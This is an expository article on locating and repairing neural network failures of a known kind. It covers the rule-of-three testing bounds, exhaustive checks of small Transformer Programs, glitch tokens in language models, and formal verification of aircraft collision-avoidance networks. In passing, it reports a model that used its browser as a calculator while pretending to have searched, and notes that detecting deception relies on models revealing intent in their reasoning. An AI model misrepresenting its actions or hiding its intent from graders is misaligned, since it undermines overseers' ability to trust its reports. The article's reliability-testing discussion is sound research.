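# Finding and repairing neural network failures whose kind is known but whose location is not

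## Why knowing the kind of failure is not enough to fix it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical weights. Developers train it by showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights in small steps until errors become rare, rather than by writing out the rules it follows. Neural networks read images, steer cars, recommend manoeuvres to aircraft and write text, and they all make mistakes. Developers can often describe a mistake exactly. For example, a network that should count repeated symbols may answer six when there are seven, a driverless car may pass a stopped school bus, or a filter against violent text may let a violent sentence through. But the developers do not have a list of the inputs that cause the mistake.

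In ordinary software, a programmer can usually follow one failing input through the code to the faulty line, and correcting that line also corrects the result for every other input that runs through it. A neural network has no such line. In *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) write that a programmer can typically use a counterexample to fix a bug, but that using one to improve a network is "far more complicated".

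### Terms and notation

Write X for the input space, the set of all inputs the network could receive in the use under discussion, and f for the network, so that f(x) is its output on input x. A failure test c takes an input together with its output and returns 1 if the pair is a failure of the known kind and 0 if it is not. The test can be a rule, a program or a person. The failure set is then

F = { x ∈ X : c(x, f(x)) = 1 }.

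Knowing the kind of failure means having the test c, while knowing its location means having F, or at least a description of F good enough to tell whether a new input belongs to it. In principle c determines F, but finding F by brute force requires running the network and the test on every x in X.

How often users meet the failure depends on how frequently each input in X turns up, which is described by a distribution D. The failure rate p is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in F. This rate can be low even if F holds billions of inputs, as long as almost nobody sends them, and a single input in F can make it high if everybody types it. Many language models also choose their words partly at random, so they can pass on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. Each prompt then has its own failure probability, and *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*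 (2026) points out that seeing zero failures in a finite number of runs does not prove that this probability is zero.

Researchers sort failures into kinds in different ways. *ProbeLLM* (2026) defines a failure mode as a set of failures with a common underlying cause. The test c sorts failures by observable behavior, regardless of cause, so two inputs can fail c for unrelated reasons.

### What developers may and may not know

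Sometimes developers know both the kind of failure and where it happens. For example, if a user reports that a particular prompt produces a wrong answer, the developers can block the prompt or add corrected examples of it to the training data. This can still be laborious, for the reason Dong and colleagues give, but the developers can check whether the reported case now works.

At the other extreme, the developers do not know the kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. It bounds the chance that the next output will contain a failure unlike any found in testing, and the developer may check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough. Under one of the paper's definitions, a failure is unlike earlier ones if none of the fixes already in place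 would have dealt with it.

The case where c exists and F is missing lies between these. One example is a misbehaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It was unknown until it appeared with GPT-5.1, after which OpenAI had a name for it and an automated grader to detect it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used that grader to predict how often a later model, GPT-5.4, would do the same. Although the kind of failure was known and could be detected automatically, their prediction was too low by a factor of 21. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and measured 35.2 after release, an error they attributed mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

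Li and colleagues think known failures are the easier problem, because developers can often handle them with fixes or contingency plans. Their examples partly explain this view. In them, an AI agent leaks a secret key, deletes an important database or installs a malicious package. Software can often recognise such an action as the agent attempts it, so a guard can stop it whatever the input was, and nobody needs to know F. This works when it is practical to run c on every output. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, exclude that case from their formal setting by assuming that c is too slow or expensive to run on everything in deployment. A guard may also fail to stop a driverless car from passing stopped school buses, because the guard would itself have to recognise the stopped bus, which may be what the network got wrong.

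### Average-case and worst-case performance

Average-case performance is the expected score on inputs drawn from D. Worst-case performance is the lowest score on any input in X, so on a pass-or-fail test it is perfect only if F is empty. A network that fails once in a million uses has a nearly perfect average score but still fails in the worst case.

By early 2018, some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, had argued that good average performance would not be enough for powerful systems. A system that can quickly do irreversible damage must never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability. The proposed remedies were to train an adversary to search for catastrophic inputs, to prove that none exist, or to look inside the network and understand what it was computing. But there were already doubts that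 an adversary would be enough. It can search hard and still miss kinds of failure that will eventually occur in the world, and even if it caught everything, the developers would have no strong argument that it had.

Ziegler and colleagues applied this framing in experiments by separating a score for ordinary performance, which standard training already improves, from a yes-or-no test for catastrophe. The separation is useful because training for better average performance does little to fix failures in F. Training changes weights in response to errors on the examples it uses, so an input that never appears produces no correction. If p is one in a million, a million training examples drawn from D contain about one member of F.

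A gap in a network's training data can go unnoticed in testing. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studies networks with a restricted design that lets researchers extract the trained computation as readable Python code. One network had to label each symbol in a short sequence with the number of times it occurs. It scored 100% on its sampled test set, but its training data contained no example whose answer was seven, so seven was not among its possible outputs. Given seven copies of the same symbol, the program counted them correctly but returned six.

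### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a tester draws n inputs independently from D and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, a clean result has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% level. Taking logarithms, n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

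This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting a series of operations without complications. They took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and stated it for n above 30. The table applies it to a service with a billion uses a day.

| Tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
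|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 700,000 | about 4.3 in a million | about 4,300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is realistic, since people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025 (United Nations University, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*). Typical evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), which puts them near the top row of the table, where a model can get a perfect score and still fail millions of times a day.

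The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the failure test catches every failure in them. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues had about 700,000 sampled conversations and claimed a detection threshold of roughly 2.9 in 100,000 for new kinds of misbehaviour. This is almost seven times higher than 3/n, because they required at least ten occurrences before relying on their audit to detect a pattern and allowed for up to ten new patterns at once.

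Measuring a small failure rate takes more tests than ruling it out. About 300,000 tests without a failure rule out a rate of one in 100,000, but estimating that rate to within about 10% takes some 10 million runs, according to both *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) and *SCARCE* (2026). *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compares a language model before and after safety training, uses the difference to make failures more common, and extrapolates back to the model as it stands. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs and an unlabelled scan that takes little compute, it estimated rates down to about one in 100,000 for versions of one fairly small model. This greatly reduces the work of measuring the rate, but a developer who learns the rate still has to find the inputs that cause the failures.

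### How large input spaces are

If sampling is weak, the alternative is to check every input, which is possible for a few networks. Lee and colleagues ran a counting network on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols and found 42 wrong answers, or about one in 8,000. A random test of 3,000 sequences drawn uniformly from the same set would miss all 42 about 69% of the time.

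The number of cases to check grows very fast with the number of inputs. A network with 5 numerical inputs, tested at ten values of each, has 10⁵ = 100,000 grid points, which a laptop can handle. A small greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and ten brightness levels for each pixel make 10⁷⁸⁴ possible pictures. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 gives 50,000¹⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Even the 100,000-point grid is incomplete if the inputs are continuous, since a failure can lie between neighbouring points.

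The problem is easier than these counts imply in one respect, because nearly all of the 10⁷⁸⁴ pictures look like static and nobody will ever submit them. A developer who cares only about ordinary use can ignore most of X and concentrate on the part where D puts some weight. But D is estimated from past use, and attackers don't choose their inputs according to it. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and the seasons among the things that shift D. How much of X a developer can safely ignore depends on who will choose the inputs, which is usually a judgement about people.

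### Whether failures lie together

Failures often occur in clusters, which makes search much easier because finding one can lead to the rest. Kim and colleagues took templates of school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers to make roughly 100,000 versions of each, and looked at where three language models went wrong. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such values more often, they measured failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. *Where World Models Break* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks that predict how a simulated environment will develop, with new starting points close to the worst failures giving larger prediction errors than points close to middling or random cases.

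A cautious developer might not rely too heavily on this, and the papers support that caution. Kim and colleagues write that there was no prior reason to expect such patterns, and they left out combinations of model and template where failures were too rare to study, so the evidence comes from the more frequent failures. Their templates also have ready-made parameters to vary, such as the fraction of blue balls, which an open-ended conversation lacks. In *Where World Models Break*, too, the success of the search varied with the structure of the input space.

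Errors that fit the same description can also have different causes. All 42 wrong answers in the counting experiment involved a symbol that appeared six or seven times. The network could not answer seven because that label was missing, but six was an available answer, so the missing label does not explain every error. A developer who only added the label could reasonably have thought the problem was solved, but part of it would have remained.

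### When the failure test is a person

For counting, c is a few lines of code, but for many failures that people care about it is a human judgement, and someone has to be paid to make it. Judging three million outputs at 30 seconds each takes 25,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work for one person. All three million must be clean to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. Any change to the network means starting the count again, because the old results describe the previous version.

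An automated grader is cheaper but makes errors of its own. If it wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, then among three million outputs with a true failure rate of one in a million, it raises about 3,000 false alarms alongside 3 real failures, and a person has to sort through them. Williams and colleagues used a language model as grader and acknowledge that such measurements may be imperfect. They add that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning, which future models may not do. Relying on human judgement also rules out formal proof. Ziegler and colleagues could not use verification because nobody can formally specify the failure they chose.

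### Four ways to search

Random sampling means drawing inputs from D, or from recorded use that stands in for D, and running the failure test on the outputs. It is the only usual method that measures the failure rate directly, and it requires no theory of where failures lie. The number of samples needed to find a failure rises in proportion to 1/p. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Testers can sample suspicious inputs more often and correct for the bias afterwards, as Kim and colleagues do, provided an early sample contains enough failures to show which inputs to favour.

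Adversarial search looks for inputs that cause the failure, rather than a representative sample. The adversary may be a person writing difficult cases, an algorithm that adjusts an input step by step to produce a bad output, or another network. It can find failures that sampling would take centuries to hit. But an empty result is hard to interpret without knowing how good the adversary was. In an example from the 2018 discussion, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The search then finds twenty failures in about 24 days but needs 68 years to find thirty, so the developers can infer very little from its early success about how many remain.

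Coverage-guided testing borrows from software engineering. The tester chooses a coverage metric, which is meant to measure how much of the network's behaviour or input space the tests have exercised, and favours new inputs that raise it. Testers hope these inputs will expose failures that earlier tests missed. According to Li and colleagues, testers of conventional programs typically aim for uniform coverage of inputs and outputs, while testers of AI systems aim to cover how people will actually use the system. A test suite can do well on one and badly on the other. Experiments have to establish whether networks tested with high coverage have few remaining failures.

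An exhaustive check runs c on every input in a bounded set, and formal verification seeks the same certainty for a whole region of inputs without listing them. According to Dong and colleagues, a verification attempt can end in a proof, a counterexample, or no answer, for instance because time ran out. Only this approach can show that F is empty within the region, but it needs a formal statement of the failure, and in 2020 the tools did not yet scale to some real networks. A proof is also about a mathematical encoding of the network, and Lee and colleagues point out that someone still has to show that the encoding represents the program accurately.

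### Two questions to ask of any repair

Let S, a subset of F, be the failures that a search has found. The developers repair the system by changing the network, its training data or the software around it, and the repaired system has a new failure set F′.

A repair generalises to the extent that inputs in F but outside S no longer appear in F′. A network can instead memorise corrections for the inputs in S and fail everywhere else as before. If F holds a million equally likely inputs and the search found a hundred, memorising them lowers the failure rate by one part in ten thousand, yet the network passes all hundred tests when they are re-run. Only a fresh search, preferably by a different method, can distinguish memorisation from a general repair. A common repair is to retrain on the results of adversarial search. Dong and colleagues note that this typically improves robustness to such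 attacks but guarantees nothing, and that attackers who adapt to the retrained network often succeed again. Their own method divides the input space until it reaches small regions where counterexamples closely resemble each other. Repairing one counterexample then often repairs its neighbours, and a verifier confirms the result for the region.

A repair can make the network fail on inputs it used to handle correctly. Some of these inputs are members of F′ that were not in F, and c will detect them if it is run on them. The other new failures are of a different kind, so finding them requires a separate measure of ordinary performance. For example, a text filter that rejects every sentence lets no violent ones through, but it is useless. Dong and colleagues count a repair as successful if the required property holds, however much the network has changed, and separately measure the repaired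 network's fidelity to the original, which they report as 97.51%. The repair was supposed to change some outputs, so the remaining 2.49% is not all damage, but we can't tell from this percentage alone how much of it is.

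## Small input sets that can be checked in full

Exhaustive checking is practical when a network accepts only short inputs built from a few symbols, as the counting network of Lee and colleagues does. That network is a Transformer Program, a restricted kind of transformer that Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, processes a sequence in layers, and in each layer components called attention heads move information between positions. An ordinary attention head blends values from many positions, which makes it hard to interpret. A head in a Transformer Program does one simple thing, such as copying a value from one position or counting the positions that match a rule, so the extracted Python code is readable.

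Each component of the network begins training with a mixture of options and gradually settles on one, because small weight adjustments don't work on all-or-nothing choices. Accuracy can fall in the process. One addition network got 90.50% of its answers completely right while it still used mixtures, but the Python code extracted from it at that moment got only 14.16% right. A correctness result therefore applies only to the version checked. For the exhaustive checks of repaired networks described here, Lee and colleagues ran the final network, with all its choices settled, rather than the Python code.

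### Counting repeated symbols

The counting network turns [1, 5, 1, 2] into [2, 1, 2, 1], since 1 occurs twice and the other values once. For a position holding a 4, the extracted code marks every position that holds a 4 and counts the marks. It then scores every available answer label and outputs the one with the highest score. The labels come from the answers in the training data, so when this network was given seven copies of 4, it had no label for the count it had reached.

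The answer seven could be missing from the training data because only six of all the sequences of up to seven values require it, one for each symbol. Lee and colleagues typically requested 20,000 training examples, and a uniformly drawn set of that size would contain none of the six about 70% of the time. A test set drawn the same way would tend to have the same gap.

The whole domain, with six symbols and lengths from one to seven, contains

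6 + 6² + 6³ + 6⁴ + 6⁵ + 6⁶ + 6⁷ = 335,922 sequences.

Lee and colleagues ran a second network, with the same configuration but different random starting weights, on every input sequence. It failed on 42, including all six sequences made of seven identical values. The other 36 came from a group of 216 sequences in which some value occurs exactly six times, so the network answered most sequences with this feature correctly.

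A uniform random test of 3,000 sequences would miss all 42 about 69% of the time. With 2,000 sequences, the number of test cases Lee and colleagues used for some of their other networks, this rises to about 78%.

This calculation assumes that the tester draws sequences uniformly. If the tester instead picked one of the seven lengths with equal probability and then filled a sequence of that length with random symbols, most of the sample would be sequences of five values or fewer, which cannot contain a failure. The probability of missing all 42 failures would then be at least 93%.

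Lee and colleagues repaired the failure by changing the training data and training the whole network again. In the new data, 45% of the examples were built to have large counts. Of these, 60% consisted of one value repeated throughout, and in the rest a single value filled at least half the positions. These examples added the label seven to the training data and gave the network many more examples with a count of six. Five networks were trained from different random starts, and all five answered all 335,922 sequences correctly. Because the rules of the task define the right answer for every sequence, the same check would have caught any errors the repair had introduced.

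Reading the repaired code would not have given the same assurance. On seven copies of 4, the repaired program again counts seven, but this count alone favours the label six. Seven still scores higher because another operation adds the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and the weight on that total favours seven by a larger margin. The final scores are 67.8 for seven and 54.4 for six. The unrepaired program already contained both operations. Someone reading the code could follow the arithmetic for this input, but would have to repeat it for other inputs to know that the correct label always scores highest.

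### A sorting repair that added failures

Lee and colleagues tried the same approach on a network that sorts up to six values, each from 0 to 4, which gives 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = 19,530 possible sequences. The network they first examined returned [1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3] when given six copies of 3, so they again added training examples with many repeated values. All five retrained networks correctly sorted every sequence of six identical values, but the average number of failures across all 19,530 sequences rose from 11 to about 48. Re-testing only the failures targeted by the repair would have missed this increase.

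| Training data for sorting | Failures in each of five networks | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random examples | 13, 9, 4, 9, 20 | 11.0 |
| 45% with large counts | 76, 47, 33, 34, 49 | 47.8 |
| 15% with large counts | 262, 85, 62, 31, 67 | 101.4 |
| 30% with large counts | 579, 128, 397, 29, 16 | 229.8 |
| 30% modelled on the remaining failures | 13, 15, 51, 22, 67 | 33.6 |
| 30% hard cases, keeping varied ordinary examples | 68, 1, 4, 0, 2 | 15.0 |
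| 50% hard cases, keeping varied ordinary examples | 1, 22, 5, 14, 16 | 11.6 |

Lee and colleagues' analysis suggested that repeated hard examples had displaced distinct ordinary ones from the training data. This may do more harm in sorting than in counting. A training set of 20,000 examples could include much of the sorting domain but only about 6% of the counting domain, so the counting network had to handle mostly unfamiliar sequences anyway. When they kept a varied base of ordinary examples and mixed in the hard cases, one of five networks had no failures. They do not claim a reliable repair, since this was one success in about 30 retraining runs.

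I think that recipe is worth considering despite its mean of 15 failures, which comes almost entirely from one bad network. The median fell from 9 failures to 2. Even an unreliable recipe is useful with an exhaustive check, because a developer can train several networks and keep the one with no failures. Sampling makes this selection much harder. A uniform sample of 2,000 sequences would almost certainly reveal failures in the network with 68, but about 90% of the time it would miss the failure in the network that has only one.

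### Using a solver instead of running every input

A solver can sometimes determine whether any input makes a network fail without running every input. Lee and colleagues used Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. They translated the network's operations and weights into constraints and added another requiring the network's answer to be wrong. Each solution was a candidate counterexample, which they ran through the extracted Python code. If the code gave the correct answer, they excluded the candidate and searched again, up to twenty times. This search found the failure on seven copies of 4.

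If Z3 proves that no solution exists, the network has no failures among the inputs described by the constraints, provided that the translation is faithful and the requirement is complete. In another task, the network had to list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent, with ties in order of first appearance. The constraints left out the rule for ties, so passing the check would not have shown that the network ordered ties correctly.

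In these experiments the solver was slower than brute force. For a harder version of the counting task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to verify all sequences of six values and had not finished sequences of seven after eight hours. Lee and colleagues then ran the program on all 279,936 sequences of seven values and found no failures. Neither check covered the roughly 1.7 million possible sequences of eight values, although the network's training data included sequences of that length.

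The repaired counting networks show why a clean result cannot be assumed to hold for longer inputs. The labels in the repaired program that Lee and colleagues traced stop at seven. Eight copies of one symbol lie just outside the checked domain, and a program with those labels would get them wrong for the same reason that the original failed on seven. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) connects C-RASP, a simple programming language that captures computations transformers can express, to existing checkers for Lustre, a language for programs that process a stream of data step by step. Applying a proof about a C-RASP program to a trained network would still require a further argument.

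### Single tokens in a language model

Language models have too many possible inputs to check, but their vocabularies are small enough for a developer to test every token. The tokenizer for the openly released gpt-oss models has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. Testing them all is worthwhile because models handle some of their own tokens very badly. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* describes how GPT-4 returned "jndl" or "JDL" when asked to repeat that string. The string has its own token, possibly because a Reddit user with a similar name had posted more than 160,000 times in a forum devoted to counting.

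Such tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer separately from the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. The developers then train the model, often on different text. The model represents each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. If a string was common in the tokenizer's text but hardly occurs in the model's, its embedding stays close to its starting value or shrinks towards zero. When a user types the string, the model receives an embedding it has never learned to interpret.

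Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found several ways this happens. Merging leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as the token TheNitrome in the tokenizer of the early language model GPT-2. The tokenizer seldom produces it because it nearly always goes on to form the longer token for the username TheNitromeFan. A single odd document can also be responsible, as in the code model StarCoder2, where Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to one file that demonstrated how long a Java variable name can be. Apart from vocabulary size, the main factor was a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed under-trained tokens, while GPT-J, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 200. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer is about the same size but was built from the model's own training data,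 had 10.

To find these tokens, Land and Bartolo first ranked the vocabulary by signals in the model's weights. Most models have separate embeddings for reading a token and for producing it. For those models they used the length of the reading embedding, since a very short one suggests that training hardly ever touched it. Other models use the same embedding for both purposes. Training teaches these models never to produce an unused token, which pushes the embeddings of all such tokens in a similar direction. So Land and Bartolo took a set T of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, averaged their embeddings to get a reference vector u, and measured how far each token's embedding e points away from it:

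u = (1/|T|) Σ eᵢ, summed over the tokens i in T,

d(e) = 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖).

A value of d near zero makes a token suspicious. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with three prompts that strongly encourage the model to repeat a given string. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it less than a 1% probability on all three prompts. Typically 5–50% of the tested tokens were confirmed, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary, although the share was higher in some models. In Google's Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 of the 256,000 tokens.

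Testing only the top-ranked tokens saves work but misses some failures. To measure how many, Land and Bartolo tested essentially the whole vocabulary of OLMo, a model with public training data, and found 191 failures among 49,575 tokens. The top 2% of the ranking contained 175 of them, or 92%. The other 16 were scattered among the roughly 48,600 tokens that the shortcut would have skipped. *GlitchMiner* (2024) instead uses gradients to choose which tokens to test.

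Both the full test and the shortcut can miss failures, even for single tokens. Land and Bartolo excluded tokens that hold only part of a character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text, because neither kind can be put in a test prompt. They also acknowledge that a token can pass their strict test and still cause errors elsewhere.

A later case shows that searching only for short embeddings can miss problem tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) used the public weights of gpt-oss to look for problem tokens in GPT-5, whose weights are secret but whose tokenizer is closely related. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word in Malayalam. About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, but most of these were reserved tokens and unused bytes. Many of the strange tokens that a user could type, including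 Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, had unusually long embeddings. When Finke asked the models to translate 50 of the Chinese tokens, they failed on many.

### What counts as a failed token, and how to repair it

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models without ranking them first. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it, and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. Between 12% and 20% of each model's vocabulary failed. This does not show that the problem has grown since 2024, because the failure test is much broader. A model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters, and between 15% and 29% of the glitch tokens failed only the counting question. Results from a looser test are therefore less closely tied to poor training. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*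 (2024), which uses repetition as its test, reports that glitch tokens make up more than 2% of all tokens in three real datasets, which is hard to explain if they are all strings that were rare in training.

Preventing the problem takes less work than repairing it. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, before the full one. Researchers have tried three kinds of repair on finished models. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, correcting the network's internal signals as it runs fixed 24.6% of glitch tokens on average, editing the embeddings of the affected tokens fixed 58.4%, and attaching a small extra network fixed 70.7%. *GlitchProber* (2024) uses the first method.

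Tang and colleagues wanted a repair that would not change the model. A string that forms one token can usually be written as several shorter tokens, so they first tried deleting the merge rules that create the glitch tokens. On Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300 others, because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. In another model, for instance, deleting the rule for the fragment "rastructure" prevented the tokenizer from forming the working token "Infrastructure". As with the sorting network, only checking the whole set revealed that the repair had increased the number of failures.

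Their second method, GlitchPatch, keeps all the merge rules. After tokenization, it replaces each listed glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. They choose each replacement by testing several candidates on the model, and they keep the original token if none passes. This fixed 85.1% of glitch tokens. It broke no normal ones, because any text without a listed token reaches the model unchanged.

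The test prompts were worded differently from those used to choose the replacements, but they also covered repeating, spelling and counting. The benefit was smaller on other tasks. When Tang and colleagues asked five models to answer questions about names containing glitch tokens, copy them into text or complete code with them, the replacements raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%. Some of the remaining errors may not be caused by the tokens. The method can't fix others, because for 5% of the glitch tokens in one model, no sequence of normal tokens spells the same text. The list of replacements is also specific to one version of one model, so developers must rebuild it whenever the weights change. Building it took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

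### Combinations of tokens

A test of every token covers the whole vocabulary, but it tries each token in only a handful of prompts. At 1,000 tests a second, testing each of OpenAI's 201,088 tokens in one prompt takes under four minutes. Testing all of the roughly 40 billion ordered pairs of those tokens would take about 15 months at that speed, and the number of longer combinations grows with their length, as described earlier.

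Tokens that are harmless alone can cause failures in combination. In July 2026 the forum post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* described a short phrase of ordinary words and punctuation that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write as though it were continuing the user's message instead of answering it. Tang and colleagues cite the post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but the phrase contained no unusual token, and a test of single tokens would have been unlikely to find the problem. The exact wording mattered. One reader reproduced the behaviour about 70% of the time with a particular version of the prompt, while another got nothing in more than 30 attempts on Anthropic's website and succeeded only through the programming interface. A post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026), describes a follow-up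 on a related trigger made only of punctuation, in which the model was sent punctuation 649 times. Users had found both triggers by chance and shared them online.

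## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving where a network fails

A network that takes distances, angles and speeds as real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can test them all. If the network is simple enough, a solver can still cover them all by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once. Since 2017, researchers have tested this kind of formal verification on a set of small networks for preventing collisions between aircraft.

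The networks come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. Its developers had concentrated on a lookup table that gives an advisory for each combination of sensor measurements. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern on certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 neural networks that could replace the table and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

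Each network receives five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The network scores five advisories, and the system gives the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. There are five possible previous advisories, and the developers chose nine values between 0 and 100 seconds for the time.

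Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had shown a fault, the rule of three would only bound the failure rate at about 2 in a million. Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot prove that a network with continuous inputs has no faults.

### A safety requirement written as inequalities

A formal requirement has two parts, a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet everywhere in that region. Katz and colleagues wrote ten of them, φ₁ to φ₁₀. In words, φ₃ requires that if an intruder is close, directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network never advises "clear of conflict". The region is

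1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800,  −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,  ψ ≥ 3.10,  v_own ≥ 980,  v_int ≥ 960,

with angles in radians. The intruder is therefore within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its course is within about 2.4 degrees of head-on. The failure test c returns 1 if the clear-of-conflict score is the lowest of the five:

y_clear ≤ y_i for every other advisory i.

As with the counting networks, a verifier looks for an input that satisfies all of these inequalities. If none exists, φ₃ holds for that network.

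The region makes up about one part in 40 million of the volume of the ranges in φ₇, which allow the intruder any direction and heading. If a tester drew 1.5 million inputs uniformly from those ranges, there would be only about a 4% chance that any would land in the region. The proof of φ₃ is just as narrow. It excludes an intruder 2,000 feet away, and because the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second at these speeds, it covers only the last second before they meet.

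### From infinitely many inputs to a finite number of cases

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. A unit adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is therefore either on, and passes its value through, or off, and outputs zero. If we fix which units are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the output is a linear function of the inputs. The input space divides into pieces, and the network is linear on each piece.

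A network with one input and two ReLU units is enough to show how a solver uses this. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − w · ReLU(x − 0.5), with w = 2 and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1,

and suppose that f(x) must be at least 0.1 for every x from 0.2 to 1.

The solver first tries to prove this for the whole interval by bounding the output. The simplest bound takes the lowest value of ReLU(x), which is 0.2, and subtracts the highest value of 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5), which is 1. This gives f(x) ≥ −0.8, which is true but too weak to be useful, because the two extremes occur at opposite ends of the interval. A better bound keeps track of x. Between 0.2 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) never rises above the straight line joining its end points, 0.625(x − 0.2), and so

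f(x) ≥ x − 1.25(x − 0.2) = 0.25 − 0.25x.

The right-hand side has a minimum of 0, at x = 1. That is much closer to the required 0.1, but still too low for a proof.

The solver then splits the problem according to whether the unit ReLU(x − 0.5) is on. ReLU(x) needs no split because x is never negative. When the unit is off, x lies between 0.2 and 0.5 and f(x) = x, which is never below 0.2, so the solver can discard this region as safe. When the unit is on, x lies between 0.5 and 1 and f(x) = 1 − x, which drops below 0.1 once x passes 0.9. The solver returns a counterexample, such as x = 0.95.

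For an ACAS Xu network, the procedure is the same but in five dimensions. The conditions that keep each unit on or off are linear inequalities, so each piece is a solid with flat sides, and linear programming, a standard method, can determine whether any point in it breaks the requirement. With 300 units, however, there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off. Many of them can never occur, but a solver that tried the combinations one at a time would still not finish.

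### What Reluplex proved and what it found

Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, to avoid most of these splits. It stores a unit's values before and after ReLU as two separate variables, allows them to be inconsistent at first, and corrects the inconsistencies as it searches for a solution. It splits on a unit only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the units, tighter bounds made it unnecessary to split on the rest. They compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three, and Z3, the general solver that Lee and colleagues used on their counting networks, solved none.

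| Requirement, in short | Networks where it held | Violated | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁: distant and much slower intruder, clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| φ₂: same situation, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
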